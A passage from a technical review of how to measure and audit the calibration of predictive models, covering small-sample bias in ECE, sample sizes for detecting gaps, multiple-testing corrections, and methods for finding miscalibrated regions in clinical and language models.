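Importance weighting did not help because the questions in different tasks overlapped too little. The classifier used to estimate the weights could usually tell the tasks apart perfectly. In an artificial test with enough overlap, the same method lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, almost exactly the score obtained with the true weights.

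A change in accuracy is not a reliable warning either, because calibration can collapse while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a calibrated judge gives scores of 25% and 75% equally often, so 50% of its answers are correct. If, on a new task, answers scored 25% are correct 75% of the time and answers scored 75% are correct 25% of the time, accuracy is still 50%, but every score is off by 50 points. Calibration can also fail when accuracy changes. If a judge is calibrated on the old task with accuracy and an average score of 80%, and these fall to 60% and 75% on the new task, its calibration error is at least 15 points.

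Afrin and Shihab turned the first calculation into a formal test that rejects a correction only when its error must exceed a chosen limit. In simulations, the test never wrongly rejected a correction, but with 1,024 labelled cases from each task it detected only 13% of the corrections whose error exceeded a 10-point limit. With the 16 labels available in the real transfers, it rejected none, so passing the test is almost no evidence that a correction is safe.

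Fitting a new temperature to those 16 labels was more useful, though its advantage over a temperature from other tasks was small and uncertain. Each task had only 40 answers, so results for individual transfers are noisy. Still, labels from the new task may matter more for better judges, whose scores have less room for improvement. For four stronger judges, Platt scaling fitted on the old task made 55% of transfers worse, while fitting it on 16 cases from the new task improved the average Brier score by 0.118.

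## How much data it takes to measure a calibration gap

As in the comparison of light and dark skin, chance differences between confidence and accuracy inflate expected calibration error (ECE) in small groups. A developer who wants to check calibration for a minority of patients, a rare diagnosis or a new hospital needs to know how large an ECE could arise there by chance, and how many labelled cases are needed to detect a real calibration error.

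### Why ECE is too high in small samples

Suppose a bin holds m cases and the network is perfectly calibrated on them, with a confidence of p. The fraction correct varies around p from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m). Positive and negative gaps balance out, so the average gap is zero. But ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, and for a bell-shaped distribution the average size is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. The expected size of the apparent gap is therefore

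√(2p(1 − p) / (πm))

With 300 cases in 15 equally full bins, each bin holds 20 cases. If accuracy is near 80%, the formula gives an ECE of about 7 percentage points for a network with no calibration error. The table shows how this ECE changes with the number of cases, both for that network and for one that is overconfident by 5 points in every bin.

| Cases | Calibrated, 15 bins | Calibrated, 5 bins | Overconfident by 5 points, 15 bins |
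|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| 3,000 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| 30,000 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 5.0 |

Measured ECE is therefore higher for a group of 300 people on whom the network is calibrated than for a group of 30,000 on whom it is overconfident by 5 points. In a group of 300, a real 5-point gap raises ECE by only 1.1 points, less than the 1.4 points by which ECE typically varies between samples of that size. This makes it hard to distinguish an overconfident network from a calibrated one using ECE.

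Small samples also inflate calibration error when it is measured from a smooth curve instead of bins. In *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026) trained a model on records of 8,830 heart-attack patients and tested it on random samples of another 32,000. The average distance between the calibration curve and the diagonal was 1.30 points in samples of 500 and 0.44 points in the full 32,000, although the model and the population were the same. A perfectly calibrated model would have scored 1.20 points in the samples of 500.

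A second model, trained on only 500 patients, had a real calibration error, and its measured error fell much less, from 1.94 to 1.59 points. Chance inflates the measured error most when the true error is small. Ricci Lara and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations, and they note that developers now usually recalibrate a model before measuring its calibration error, which makes the true error small.

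Maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, is even more sensitive to chance. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) calls it particularly important for high-risk uses. With 300 cases in 15 bins and 80% accuracy, even a perfectly calibrated network would typically have a largest gap of about 18 percentage points.

Using fewer bins reduces the chance error but lets real errors cancel within a bin. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* reports that a recalibrated ImageNet network had a calibration error of about 0.02 when measured with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the error was at least twice as high. That test used 25,000 images, so chance had little effect. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* warns that an analyst can fudge the result by choosing the bins, a particular concern when a regulator wants a single standard.

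### What the remedies cost

Equal-mass bins, which all hold the same number of cases, prevent a few nearly empty bins from producing extreme gaps. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method that uses the largest number of equal-mass bins for which observed frequency still rises with confidence. A 2020 version concluded that equal-mass bins give a less biased estimate than equal-width ones. But equal-mass bins do not remove the chance error, and they increase it for a calibrated network with similar accuracy in every bin. In *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, average ECE over 1,248 group-level results was 0.076 with equal-mass bins and 0.069 with equal-width bins. The two methods ranked the results almost identically.

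Bias correction subtracts the squared gap expected from chance, which is a(1 − a)/(m − 1) for a bin with m cases and a fraction a correct. If a network is 80% confident on 20 cases and gets 14 right, the squared gap is 0.1² = 0.010 and the correction is 0.7 × 0.3/19 = 0.011. The corrected estimate is slightly below zero, so a 10-point gap in 20 cases is not evidence of miscalibration. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* proves that with this correction, the number of cases needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of bins, instead of linearly. Roelofs and colleagues found the corrected estimator reliable.

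That proof covers squared error. For absolute gaps, Sadatsafavi and colleagues shrink all the observed gaps by the same factor, chosen so that the shrunken gaps plus chance error would produce the observed average. In simulations, this lowered the average apparent error of perfectly calibrated models from 2.5 to 0.8 points. For the well-calibrated heart-attack model, it lowered the estimate in samples of 500 from 1.30 to 0.67 points, still well above the 0.39 it gave with 32,000 patients. The correction also can't remove random variation. In simulations with miscalibrated models, the estimates were typically off by 1.27 points before correction and 1.24 after.

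A method by Berta and colleagues, which Sadatsafavi and colleagues discuss, divides the cases into two parts. It uses one part to predict whether the model is too high or too low at each score, then measures the error in that direction on the other part. A chance pattern in one part is unlikely to recur in the other, but the result can depend on how the analyst divides the cases.

Kernel-smoothed ECE averages outcomes over neighbouring scores, which avoids abrupt changes at the edges of bins but requires choosing how widely to smooth. Distance from calibration is the smallest average change in the scores that would make them calibrated. In the earlier example with scores of 49.9% and 50.1%, ECE is about 50 points, but the distance is at most 0.1 points because moving every score to 50% would restore calibration. The distance is much more stable, but it can stay small even when errors reverse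 decisions. Estimates of both kernel-smoothed ECE and distance from calibration are also too high in small samples, because an estimate that varies by chance but cannot be negative must average more than zero when the true value is zero.

The signed average gap avoids this bias because positive and negative errors average out over repeated samples. Its confidence interval can also include zero, whereas an ordinary bootstrap interval for an average absolute error, calculated from random resamples of the data, never includes zero, even for a perfectly calibrated model. Opposite errors at high and low scores can still cancel in the signed gap, so it needs checking at several score levels if there are enough cases.

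Proper scores such as the Brier score are not biased by sample size, but they do not measure calibration alone. An analyst can isolate part of the calibration error by fitting Platt scaling on one set of cases and measuring how much it lowers the loss on another. In simulations by Ricci Lara and colleagues, this measure barely changed with sample size, unlike ECE with either kind of bin. It needs a second labelled set, and it misses any error that Platt scaling cannot correct.

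*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) requires that a measure used to compare groups not be biased by group size and be largely unaffected by how common the outcome is. Few of the measures meet both requirements.

| Measure | Comparable across groups of different size? |
|---|---|
| ECE, with either kind of bin | Only after cutting the groups to the same size, which discards data |
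| Bias-corrected squared error | Roughly, but very noisy in small groups |
| Smoothed ECE or distance from calibration | Not without a correction |
| Signed average gap with an interval | Yes, but opposite errors can cancel |
| Brier score or log loss | Not as a measure of calibration, because base rates affect them |
| Loss removed by recalibration | Roughly, for errors that the recalibration can correct |

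For a small group, the signed gap with its interval is the best starting point, because together they show the direction of the error and how uncertain its size may be.

### Cases needed to detect a 5-point gap

Ebrahim, El-Kotory and Hussein (2026), in *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough*, give a simple formula for planning a test of the average gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size δ with a test at the 5% level, the number of cases must be at least

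n = 7.85 × (average of p(1 − p)) / δ²

The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². A result is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the extra 0.84 makes this happen in 80% of samples. For p near 0.8 and a 5-point gap, n = 7.85 × 0.16/0.0025, or about 500 cases. Detecting a 2.5-point gap takes four times as many. If the subgroup makes up 1% of patients, a hospital would have to label about 50,000 randomly chosen cases to get 500 from the subgroup, so it would do better to sample the subgroup directly.

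For rare events, a study may need to detect gaps smaller than 5 points. When the average risk is 10%, a 5-point gap means the model is off by half the true risk. About 280 cases are enough to detect a gap that large, but detecting a 1-point gap takes about 7,100.

Five hundred cases are enough to measure only one average gap in one group. Checking ten score levels separately would take several thousand. Showing that two groups of equal size differ by 5 points takes about 1,000 cases in each, because chance affects both estimates. The cases must also be ones the model was not trained on. A standard logistic regression's average prediction always equals the event rate on its training data, so the average gap there is zero however wrong the model is on other data.

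Repeated measurements of the same case add less information than an equal number of independent ones. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) audits the confidence of language models that answer each prompt several times. Answers to one prompt often share the same mistake, so the paper's test treats each prompt, not each answer, as an independent observation. If an audit collects ten answers to each of 100 prompts, and errors on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 answers provide only as much information as 1,000/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 180, independent ones. The same applies to several scans of one patient.

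### Testing many groups

At the 5% level, a test of a calibrated group gives a false alarm one time in 20. If a developer tests 20 such groups independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated a smaller version with tests for four kinds of error, such as risks that are too high overall or too extreme. When the model was correct, uncorrected tests gave at least one false alarm in 16% to 18% of datasets.

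Reporting only the worst group has a similar effect. Among 20 calibrated groups of 100 cases each, with accuracy near 80%, the largest apparent gap would typically be about 8.5 points. Small groups are the most likely to produce such gaps. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) studies how much clinical models disagree about the same patients, rather than calibration, but its largest estimate also came from a subgroup with substantial uncertainty. Its data gave adequate statistical power for 75% of the groups defined by one attribute, 31% of those defined by two, and none of those defined by three. Audits that search for groups not defined in advance can set a minimum group size, as *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (2023) allows.

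The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. With 20 groups, each test uses a level of 0.25%. Holm's method gives the same protection and detects more real errors. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next smallest with 5%/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. In the simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues, these two corrections and a more elaborate procedure all kept false alarms at about 5%.

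Simultaneous intervals apply the same idea to the size of the gaps. For 20 groups, the developer draws 99.75% intervals instead of 95% ones, so that all 20 contain the true gaps at least 95% of the time. For 500 cases with accuracy near 80%, this widens the interval from 3.5 to 5.4 points on either side of the estimate. Keeping an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap in any one group takes about 960 cases per group instead of 500, or about 1,200 with 100 groups. The number of cases needed per group rises slowly as groups are added, but few datasets have 1,200 cases in each of 100 groups.

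### When no gap is found

A test may find no significant gap only because it had too few cases. Dey and colleagues point out that, for language-model confidence, failing to reject the hypothesis of zero error does not show that the error is small. To show that, an auditor must choose a tolerance beforehand, then either reject the hypothesis that the error is at least that large or calculate an upper bound on the error that falls below the tolerance.

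They give one such bound, which makes few assumptions about how errors are distributed. It is cautious when applied to the average gap. With 1,000 prompts and an observed gap of zero, it still allows a true gap of up to 11 points. Lowering that limit below 5 points takes about 4,750 prompts. A standard calculation based on the bell curve needs far fewer. For accuracy near 80%, about 550 independent cases give an 80% chance of ruling out a gap of 5 points or more if the true gap is zero. If the true gap is 2 points, the same chance takes about 1,100 cases.

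Coombs, Orlando and colleagues (*A machine learning framework supporting prospective clinical decisions applied to risk prediction*, 2022) tested a logistic regression model that predicts whether a cancer patient will visit an emergency department within 60 days. A cancer centre in Utah wanted to use it to find patients for a home-care program. The test covered 28,433 encounters with 2,385 patients. About 1% of the patients, or roughly two dozen people, were Black. The table gives the calibration gap in percentage points for five of the nine groups reported.

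| Group | Share of patients | Gap | 95% interval | Rules out a gap above 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 87% | +0.5 | −0.6 to 1.5 | Yes |
| Male | 47% | +1.4 | −0.2 to 2.9 | Yes |
| Asian | 2% | +0.3 | −4.8 to 4.6 | Barely |
| Hispanic | 7% | +2.4 | −2.3 to 6.4 | No |
| Black | 1% | −6.4 | −13.4 to 1.1 | No |

All nine intervals include zero, and Coombs and colleagues concluded that the model "appeared to be largely calibrated", though they noted that some intervals were wide. Only five of the nine rule out a gap of more than 5 points in either direction. The results for Black patients are compatible with good calibration, but also with a model that underestimates risk by 13 points. For comparison, only 10% of all encounters led to an emergency visit. The model flagged patients at a predicted risk of 20%, so an underestimate that large could keep people who need home care from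 being considered for it. The results are better read as a warning sign to check with more data than as evidence of calibration.

Adjusting for nine groups would widen the interval for Black patients to about −16 to 4 points. The adjustment makes a false alarm less likely, but it makes a dangerous gap harder to rule out. A hospital that cares most about one group can avoid the wider interval by making that group its main question before looking at the data.

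A low calibration error can rest on thin evidence. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sort skin lesions into four classes, mostly using images taken with a dermatoscope (a skin magnifier), and tested it on smartphone photographs. ECE was 6.7% for people under 40, 18.8% for those aged 40 to 59 and 9.9% for those 60 and over. The low figure for the youngest group came from 209 images, of which 159 showed ordinary moles and only two showed melanomas.

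With ten equally full bins, a perfectly calibrated network as accurate as this one was for the under-40s would have an ECE of about 7% on 209 images. The low ECE therefore gives little reason to suspect a problem overall, but it is almost no evidence about melanoma. If the network were completely confident in a wrong answer for both melanomas, that would add at most about one percentage point to the ECE. The published interval of 5.3% to 8.1% does not help because, as Shakir and colleagues acknowledge, it reflects variation between five training runs on the same patients. More runs would narrow it without adding any melanomas. Even if the network had detected both, the 95% interval for its detection rate in this age group would run from 16% to 100%.

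## How audits find miscalibrated regions that nobody named in advance

The audits described so far all start with a list of groups, such as people under 40 or patients at one hospital. *Calibrate* notes that analysts usually draw up these lists by hand from their knowledge of the field. A network can pass every check on the list and still be badly miscalibrated on groups that the list leaves out. Some newer audits therefore search the data for miscalibrated regions, meaning sets of similar cases whose stated probabilities are too high or too low.

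### Listed groups and their intersections

Van Calster and colleagues suggest drawing a separate reliability diagram for each of a few groups chosen in advance, and do this by menopausal status for their ovarian-tumour model. These diagrams are easy to understand but become impractical when analysts add intersections such as women over 60 at one hospital. Ten recorded attributes with three values each define 30 groups by one attribute, 405 by two and 3,240 by three. In a dataset of 10,000 people, the average three-attribute group has about 370 members. With a Bonferroni correction for testing all 3,675 groups, each group would need about 1,700 members for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap, if accuracy is near 80%.

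More data would not help if no recorded attribute marks the region. A network might be overconfident on slightly blurred scans, or on patients whose heart and kidney readings are both a little abnormal. A list of groups to check will leave out the blurred scans if the records have no column for blur, and it will leave out those patients if nobody thinks of combining the two readings.

*On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025) shows that comparing only AUC across listed groups can miss miscalibration. The paper audits the winning entry in a 2020 melanoma-detection competition, using 10,982 images from the competition. Among people under 50, the model's AUC was 0.955 for women and 0.931 for men. Among older people, it was 0.942 for women and 0.955 for men. Neither difference was statistically significant. A test for miscalibration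 in any region then found that the model overestimated risk for some patients and underestimated it for others. Age was the recorded attribute most strongly linked to both errors.

### A test for any miscalibrated region

That test comes from *Is this model reliable for everyone?* and has four steps:

1. Split the labelled cases in two. On one part, train several models to predict the audited model's error (the outcome minus the stated probability) from the inputs.
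2. Sort the remaining cases by predicted error, largest first.
3. Go down the list, multiplying each case's actual error by its predicted error and keeping a running total. If there is a miscalibrated region, the total climbs steeply over its members and then levels off or falls.
4. Compare the highest total with the totals from simulations in which the audited model's error is exactly at the largest tolerated size.

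The researchers tried the test on a model that predicts death within a year, trained on the records of 250,000 patients at a San Francisco hospital. With audit samples of 4,000 to 8,000 patients and a tolerance of 2.5 percentage points, the test detected underestimated risk in up to 100% of repeated trials, more than five times as often as older tests. Follow-up plots showed that the error was in patients under 60 with predicted risks above 40%. An ordinary check of patients under 60 would have averaged these patients with many others at lower predicted risk.

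The test shows that a miscalibrated region exists and which inputs help identify it, but not exactly which cases belong to it or how large the gap is. Dominique and colleagues also set the tolerance to zero, so a gap too small to matter could have caused the rejection. An audit meant to guide repairs has to locate the error and measure it.

### High error is not a calibration gap

Slice discovery looks for groups of similar cases on which a model performs badly, without being given a list of groups. Among the methods reviewed in *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), GEORGE clusters the cases in each class by the network's internal features, and Spotlight searches those features for dense areas of high loss. *Domino* (2022) groups cases with similar mistakes and describes each group in words. Its evaluation scores each group on how poorly the model performs on it and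 how coherent the group is. Existing algorithms mostly search by a single criterion, such as the error rate, according to *Divisi* (2025), which presents a tool that searches by several at once.

A high error rate does not imply miscalibration, as three invented regions show:

| Region | Average confidence | Accuracy | Error rate | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint images | 60% | 60% | 40% | 0 points |
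| Familiar-looking images of a new subtype | 99% | 91% | 9% | +8 points |
| Unusual but easy images | 70% | 85% | 15% | −15 points |

A search for high error would rank the faint images first and the new subtype last, even though the new subtype's error rate is nine times what the network's confidence implies and nobody would review those cases. The network's confidence on the faint images is exactly right, and a deferral threshold would send most of them to a person.

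The method of Konforti and colleagues groups only misclassified cases. It applies to networks that first predict named concepts, such as "asymmetry", and then use them to predict the class. The method helps with debugging because it can show which wrongly predicted concepts led to a group of errors. But measuring a calibration gap also requires similar cases that the network classified correctly.

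### Grouping cases by what predicts the outcome

In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for calibration gaps directly. They group cases with similar outcome-predicting features into "pockets", then measure the average prediction minus the average outcome in each pocket. They also compare this gap between demographic groups within the same pocket, which separates calibration differences between similar patients from the effect of each group having a different mix of cases.

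The audit proceeds as follows:

1. Randomly assign 40% of the cases to model development, 30% to discovery and 30% to testing. If patients come from several hospitals, assign whole hospitals, so that no hospital appears in more than one sample.
2. On the discovery sample, train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the outcome. Two cases are similar if many trees sort them into the same final branch, or leaf. If this happens in 150 of 200 trees, their similarity is 150.
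3. Link each case to those most similar to it and divide the resulting network into pockets. Assign every test case to the pocket it most resembles, leaving out the few that fit none clearly.
4. Form a separate set of pockets with a linear method. Multiply each feature by the size of its coefficient in a linear model of the outcome, then cluster the cases on the weighted features.
5. Test a pocket only if it has enough data. For a yes/no outcome, it needs at least 100 test cases, and the model's predictions must imply at least ten events and ten non-events. If hospitals are the units, it also needs cases from at least 15 of them, and none may supply more than 20%.
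6. Calculate the gap in each remaining pocket, with simultaneous intervals that allow for the number of pockets and for similarities between patients at the same hospital. Flag a pocket if its interval excludes zero.

The forest gives little weight to irrelevant features because its trees mostly split on features that improve the prediction. But it can blur an error that follows one strong predictor, such as the number of previous illnesses, and the linear pockets capture such errors better. Each set of pockets gets half of the allowed false-alarm rate.

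To build the intervals, the researchers simulate the gaps they would see if every true gap were zero. In each of 4,999 rounds, they draw one random weight per hospital, multiply all of that hospital's errors by it, and recalculate the gap in every region. They record the largest gap relative to its standard error in each round, and treat an observed gap as real only if it is large compared with these maximums.

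The pockets do not depend on the audited model's errors, so a hospital can use the same pockets to compare several models, including commercial ones whose workings are secret. But they can miss errors that arise for reasons unrelated to the outcome. If two scanners are used on equally sick patients, for example, the choice of scanner does not predict disease, so the forest will tend to put their images in the same pockets even if the model is badly overconfident on images from one of them.

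### Where the pockets worked and failed in simulations

Modenesi and colleagues planted known errors in simulated predictions and scored each method by how well its flags matched the affected cases. The score, F₁, is 1 for an exact match and 0 if the flags catch no affected case. The table gives results for a yes/no outcome that occurs in 8% of 50,000 cases, with a planted error of 5 percentage points. The third column gives scores for groups based on a model trained to predict the audited model's errors.

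| Where the error was | Pockets | Groups based on the model's errors | Best other grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature that predicts the outcome | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Two regions with opposite errors that cancel overall | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Data from 150 units with correlated cases | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| A feature unrelated to the outcome | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| One end of a feature that raises risk at both ends | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.28 |

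The pockets beat every alternative in 12 of 15 scenarios with errors of this size or the equivalent for continuous outcomes. With errors twice as large, they beat every alternative in only eight and lost to at least one in six. Larger errors are easier to learn from the model's own mistakes, which helps the competing method. When the researchers planted an error for only one demographic group, the pockets beat the strongest alternative in 15 of 17 scenarios, lost to it in one and were indistinguishable from it in one. These comparisons ran different groupings through the same audit, so they do not show that the pocket method is better than published slice-discovery systems.

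False alarms stayed close to the 5% target when cases were independent. But with 150 groups of correlated cases, the audit flagged at least one pocket in 41 of 450 simulations (9.1%) that had no calibration error. The researchers estimate that getting the false-alarm rate below 5% would require lowering the nominal error rate of the intervals for a single set of pockets from 1.25% to about 0.25%, but they have not confirmed this in new simulations. Hospital data often contain groups of correlated cases, so a barely significant pocket in a study with few hospitals is weak evidence of miscalibration.

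### Audits of a care-management score, an intensive-care score and X-ray classifiers

Modenesi and colleagues first applied their method to the care-management score that predicted cost instead of illness. They used 48,784 synthetic patient records released with the original study by Obermeyer and colleagues, and converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The score predicted an average of 1.35 conditions per patient, and the actual average was 1.36. Yet it was wrong in all five forest pockets. The sickest pocket held a third of the records, mainly from patients with hypertension and many earlier conditions, and there the score was 0.78 conditions too low. In the other four, it was between 0.19 and 0.72 too high. The linear pockets showed a larger error among the 3% of records with the most earlier conditions and kidney disease, where the score predicted 4.3 conditions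 and patients had 7.7.

The score underestimated the number of conditions by 0.65 more for Black patients than for White patients. About 0.2 of that difference arises because the sickest pocket held 49% of Black patients' records but 33% of White patients', and the score was about 1.2 conditions lower relative to the truth there than in the rest of the data. Most of the difference was within pockets, and in the sickest pocket it was 0.61. A model trained to predict illness had no flagged pockets and no flagged racial difference within any pocket. The records are synthetic, so these figures describe the released data and only suggest what happened to real patients.

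The next audit covered APACHE IVa, the intensive-care score that had overestimated mortality in every ethnic group in earlier work. The test sample contained 20,923 stays with a valid score at 40 hospitals.

| Pocket | Predicted mortality | Observed mortality | Gap in points (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stays | 11.0% | 8.1% | +2.9 (0.9 to 4.8) |
| Low risk, mostly without a blood-gas test | 5.4% | 2.4% | +3.0 (1.9 to 4.2) |
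| Mostly ventilated | 21.2% | 16.9% | +4.3 (0.03 to 8.5) |
| Moderate risk | 5.7% | 5.4% | +0.2 (−1.7 to 2.2) |
| Neurological | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The low-risk pocket held half of the stays, and its predicted mortality was more than twice the observed rate. Multiplying every prediction by 8.1/11.0 would correct the average, but predicted mortality would still be 1.6 points too high in the low-risk pocket and would become more than a point too low in the ventilated and moderate-risk pockets. The evidence for the ventilated pocket is weak, because its flag disappears at the stricter level that the simulations suggest for hospital data. The researchers had also already read the test outcomes for another analysis when they decided to measure these gaps.

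The audit had too little data for several comparisons. It did not test the neurological stays because one hospital supplied more than 20% of them. It could not compare Hispanic with White patients because Hispanic patients were concentrated in so few hospitals that their data were only as informative as data from about four hospitals of equal size. It compared Black with White patients in only two broad groups of stays and flagged no difference.

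In the last of these audits, two chest X-ray networks estimated the chance of an effusion (fluid around the lung). The researchers had already applied isotonic regression to both, and the average gap between predictions and outcomes was below 0.1 percentage points for each network over 9,241 test images from different patients. But in one forest pocket of 257 images, predictions were 28 points too low for one network and 23 for the other. In another pocket, made up almost entirely of X-rays taken from front to back, they were 8 and 5 points too high. The 28-point error changes the overall average by only 0.8 points because the pocket holds 3% of the images. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, so labelling mistakes may account for some of the apparent error.

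Smaller pockets locate an error more precisely but make it harder to rule one out. Another audit examined a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. It formed 37 pockets and could compare Black with White patients in 20 of them. It flagged no difference, but only 9% of Black patients' hospital stays were in pockets where the interval excluded a difference of more than 5 points. The figure was 98% for the researchers' own model of intensive-care mortality, where the audit used two broad pockets.

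### Estimating the gap for each input

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, group cases by the audited model's own errors. They treat the calibration gap as a function of the input x:

g(x) = f(x) − P(correct | x)

Here f(x) is the model's confidence. Nobody can observe g(x) directly, so the method estimates it from similar cases:

ĝ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(fᵢ − yᵢ) / Σᵢ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ²/σ²)

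For each labelled case i, fᵢ is the model's confidence, yᵢ is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and dᵢ is the case's distance from x. A case at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one at 2σ gets 0.02. Kernel averaging with these weights reduces the noise from single answers.

Distance between raw inputs may have little to do with calibration, so a small neural network learns a new representation in which to measure distance. The network is trained to make the average of ĝ², the square of the estimated local calibration gap, as large as it can. If a neighbourhood mixes equal numbers of cases from a region that is overconfident by 20 points and one that is underconfident by 20 points, the gaps cancel and ĝ² is zero. If the new representation separates the two regions, ĝ² rises to 0.04 in each.

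Trained on that reward alone, the network would also tend to place every case far from all others, so that ĝ would equal each case's own error. A perfectly calibrated model with 70% confidence would then appear to have a gap of −0.3 on every right answer and +0.7 on every wrong one, for an average ĝ² of 0.21. To guard against this, the method penalizes any case whose neighbours' weights add up to less than 20. It also chooses the settings whose estimated gaps most improve the Brier score on separate validation data.

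On artificial data with one overconfident, one underconfident and one calibrated cluster, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true calibration gaps. The estimates were less accurate when the gaps were small and changed sign over short distances. A network trained to predict each case's error directly, without averaging over neighbours, did much worse on rapidly changing gaps.

### Hidden regions in language models

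Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then audited 12 language models on four datasets, for a total of 48 model-dataset pairs. MMLU, MMLU-Pro and the medical dataset MedMCQA contain multiple-choice questions, while the task in HH-RLHF is to predict which of two responses people preferred. The models had up to 14 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, so the results do not directly describe the much larger, tuned models that most people use. Instruction tuning tends to worsen calibration and narrow the range of confidence.

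For each pair, the researchers collected the test cases with an estimated gap above 5 points and those with a gap below −5 points, and measured calibration error in each set with a smoothed version of ECE. In 18 of the 48 pairs, the error in the worse set exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. The paper reports that this set held 41% of the test cases on average across those 18 pairs, but the sizes in its appendix average about 26%. By either figure, the regions are usually too large to dismiss as rare exceptions. In one of the 18 pairs, however, the region held only 0.7% of about 1,200 test questions, or roughly eight, and chance could produce a large calibration error in so few.

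Searching for the worst region can produce a large gap by chance. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the training and validation labels for six pairs, ran the whole search again, and repeated this 20 times. The table shows how much the worst region's error exceeded the overall error on the real test labels.

| Dataset and model | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3-8B | 0.135 | 0.063 |
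| HH-RLHF, Ministral-3-14B | 0.117 | 0.000 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.083 | 0.040 |
| HH-RLHF, Ministral-3-3B | 0.049 | 0.000 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.124 | 0.025 |
| MedMCQA, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.084 | 0.000 |

The real search found a worse region than the shuffled search every time, and repeated runs from different random starting points agreed closely. This is good evidence of hidden structure in these six pairs. But the shuffled search for Qwen3-8B reached 0.063, above the cutoff that defined the 18 pairs, so pairs just over that cutoff remain uncertain. Shuffling also leaves the confidence scores in place, which makes high-confidence answers look overconfident, so some of what the shuffled search found may be a real difference between high and low scores.

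The method can also use the estimated gaps to correct confidence locally. If the model seems overconfident, the method multiplies its confidence by 1 − tanh(α|ĝ|), where ĝ is the estimated gap and α is fitted on validation data. If the model seems underconfident, the method raises its confidence in a similar way. With α = 1 and an estimated gap of 20 points, a confidence of 90% becomes 72%. Averaged over the 12 models, this reduced calibration error in both the overconfident and the underconfident regions without harming calibration elsewhere. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved overall calibration, but they were less consistent within regions and often made well-calibrated cases worse. The local correction outperformed isotonic regression most where the estimated gap varied most between inputs.

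In several model families, this variation grew with model size. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that larger models improve faster in some subjects than in others, so their confidence doesn't match their accuracy in some areas. They did not test this explanation, and the trend itself is tentative because they had only three sizes per family.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
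|---|---|---|
| Listed groups | A recorded attribute and several hundred labelled cases for each group | Regions that no listed attribute marks |
| Test for any miscalibrated region | A few thousand labelled cases | The exact location and size of the gap |
| Pockets | Features that predict the outcome, and enough cases, events and hospitals in each pocket | Errors unrelated to the outcome, and opposite errors within a pocket |
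| Learned local gap | A numerical representation of each input and, in the language-model study, 12,000 to 193,000 labelled cases | Small gaps that change rapidly between inputs |

Nobody has compared the pockets with the learned local gap on the same data. Simulations by Modenesi and colleagues suggest that grouping by the model's errors works better when those errors are unrelated to the outcome, or when they occur only at one end of a feature's range although both ends raise risk. Grouping by the outcome usually works better when the errors follow the features that predict it, though the advantage was less consistent for larger errors. Pockets are also easier to describe to a doctor. When Kobalczyk and van der Schaar inspected the regions for one model on MMLU-Pro, each region mixed subjects, so the subject labels did not explain where the model went wrong.

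None of these methods can detect errors in the recorded outcomes, or miscalibration on kinds of input that are absent from the labelled data.

### An order of steps for an audit

No study has tested a complete audit that combines these methods. Their data requirements suggest starting with the checks that need the fewest cases:

1. Check that the recorded outcome measures what the decision is about. Then decide how large a gap would be harmful, especially near the thresholds where people will act on the score.
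2. Split the labelled cases into a sample for searching and a sample for testing, keeping each patient's or hospital's cases together. Do not look at the test outcomes until the groups, tolerances and analysis are fixed.
3. Measure the gap overall, at several score levels, and in the few listed groups that matter most. Divide the allowed false-alarm rate between these checks and the searches that follow.
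4. Test whether any region has a gap larger than the tolerance. *Is this model reliable for everyone?* recommends using the result to decide whether a search that needs more data is worthwhile. If the test finds nothing, calculate how large a gap it could have missed.
5. If the test finds a problem, form both kinds of pockets on the search sample. Add groups based on the model's own errors, since these can catch a fault linked to a scanner or another feature that does not predict the outcome. With tens of thousands of labelled images or texts, also try a learned local gap.
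6. Report the gap and its interval for every region tested, and list the regions with too little data. Collect more labels for those where an error would be most dangerous.
7. Examine the cases in each flagged region for a cause, such as a missing input, a different camera or a misleading outcome. After repairing the model, measure the gap again on new cases, because a correction fitted to a region will look better on the cases that revealed the problem than on later ones.

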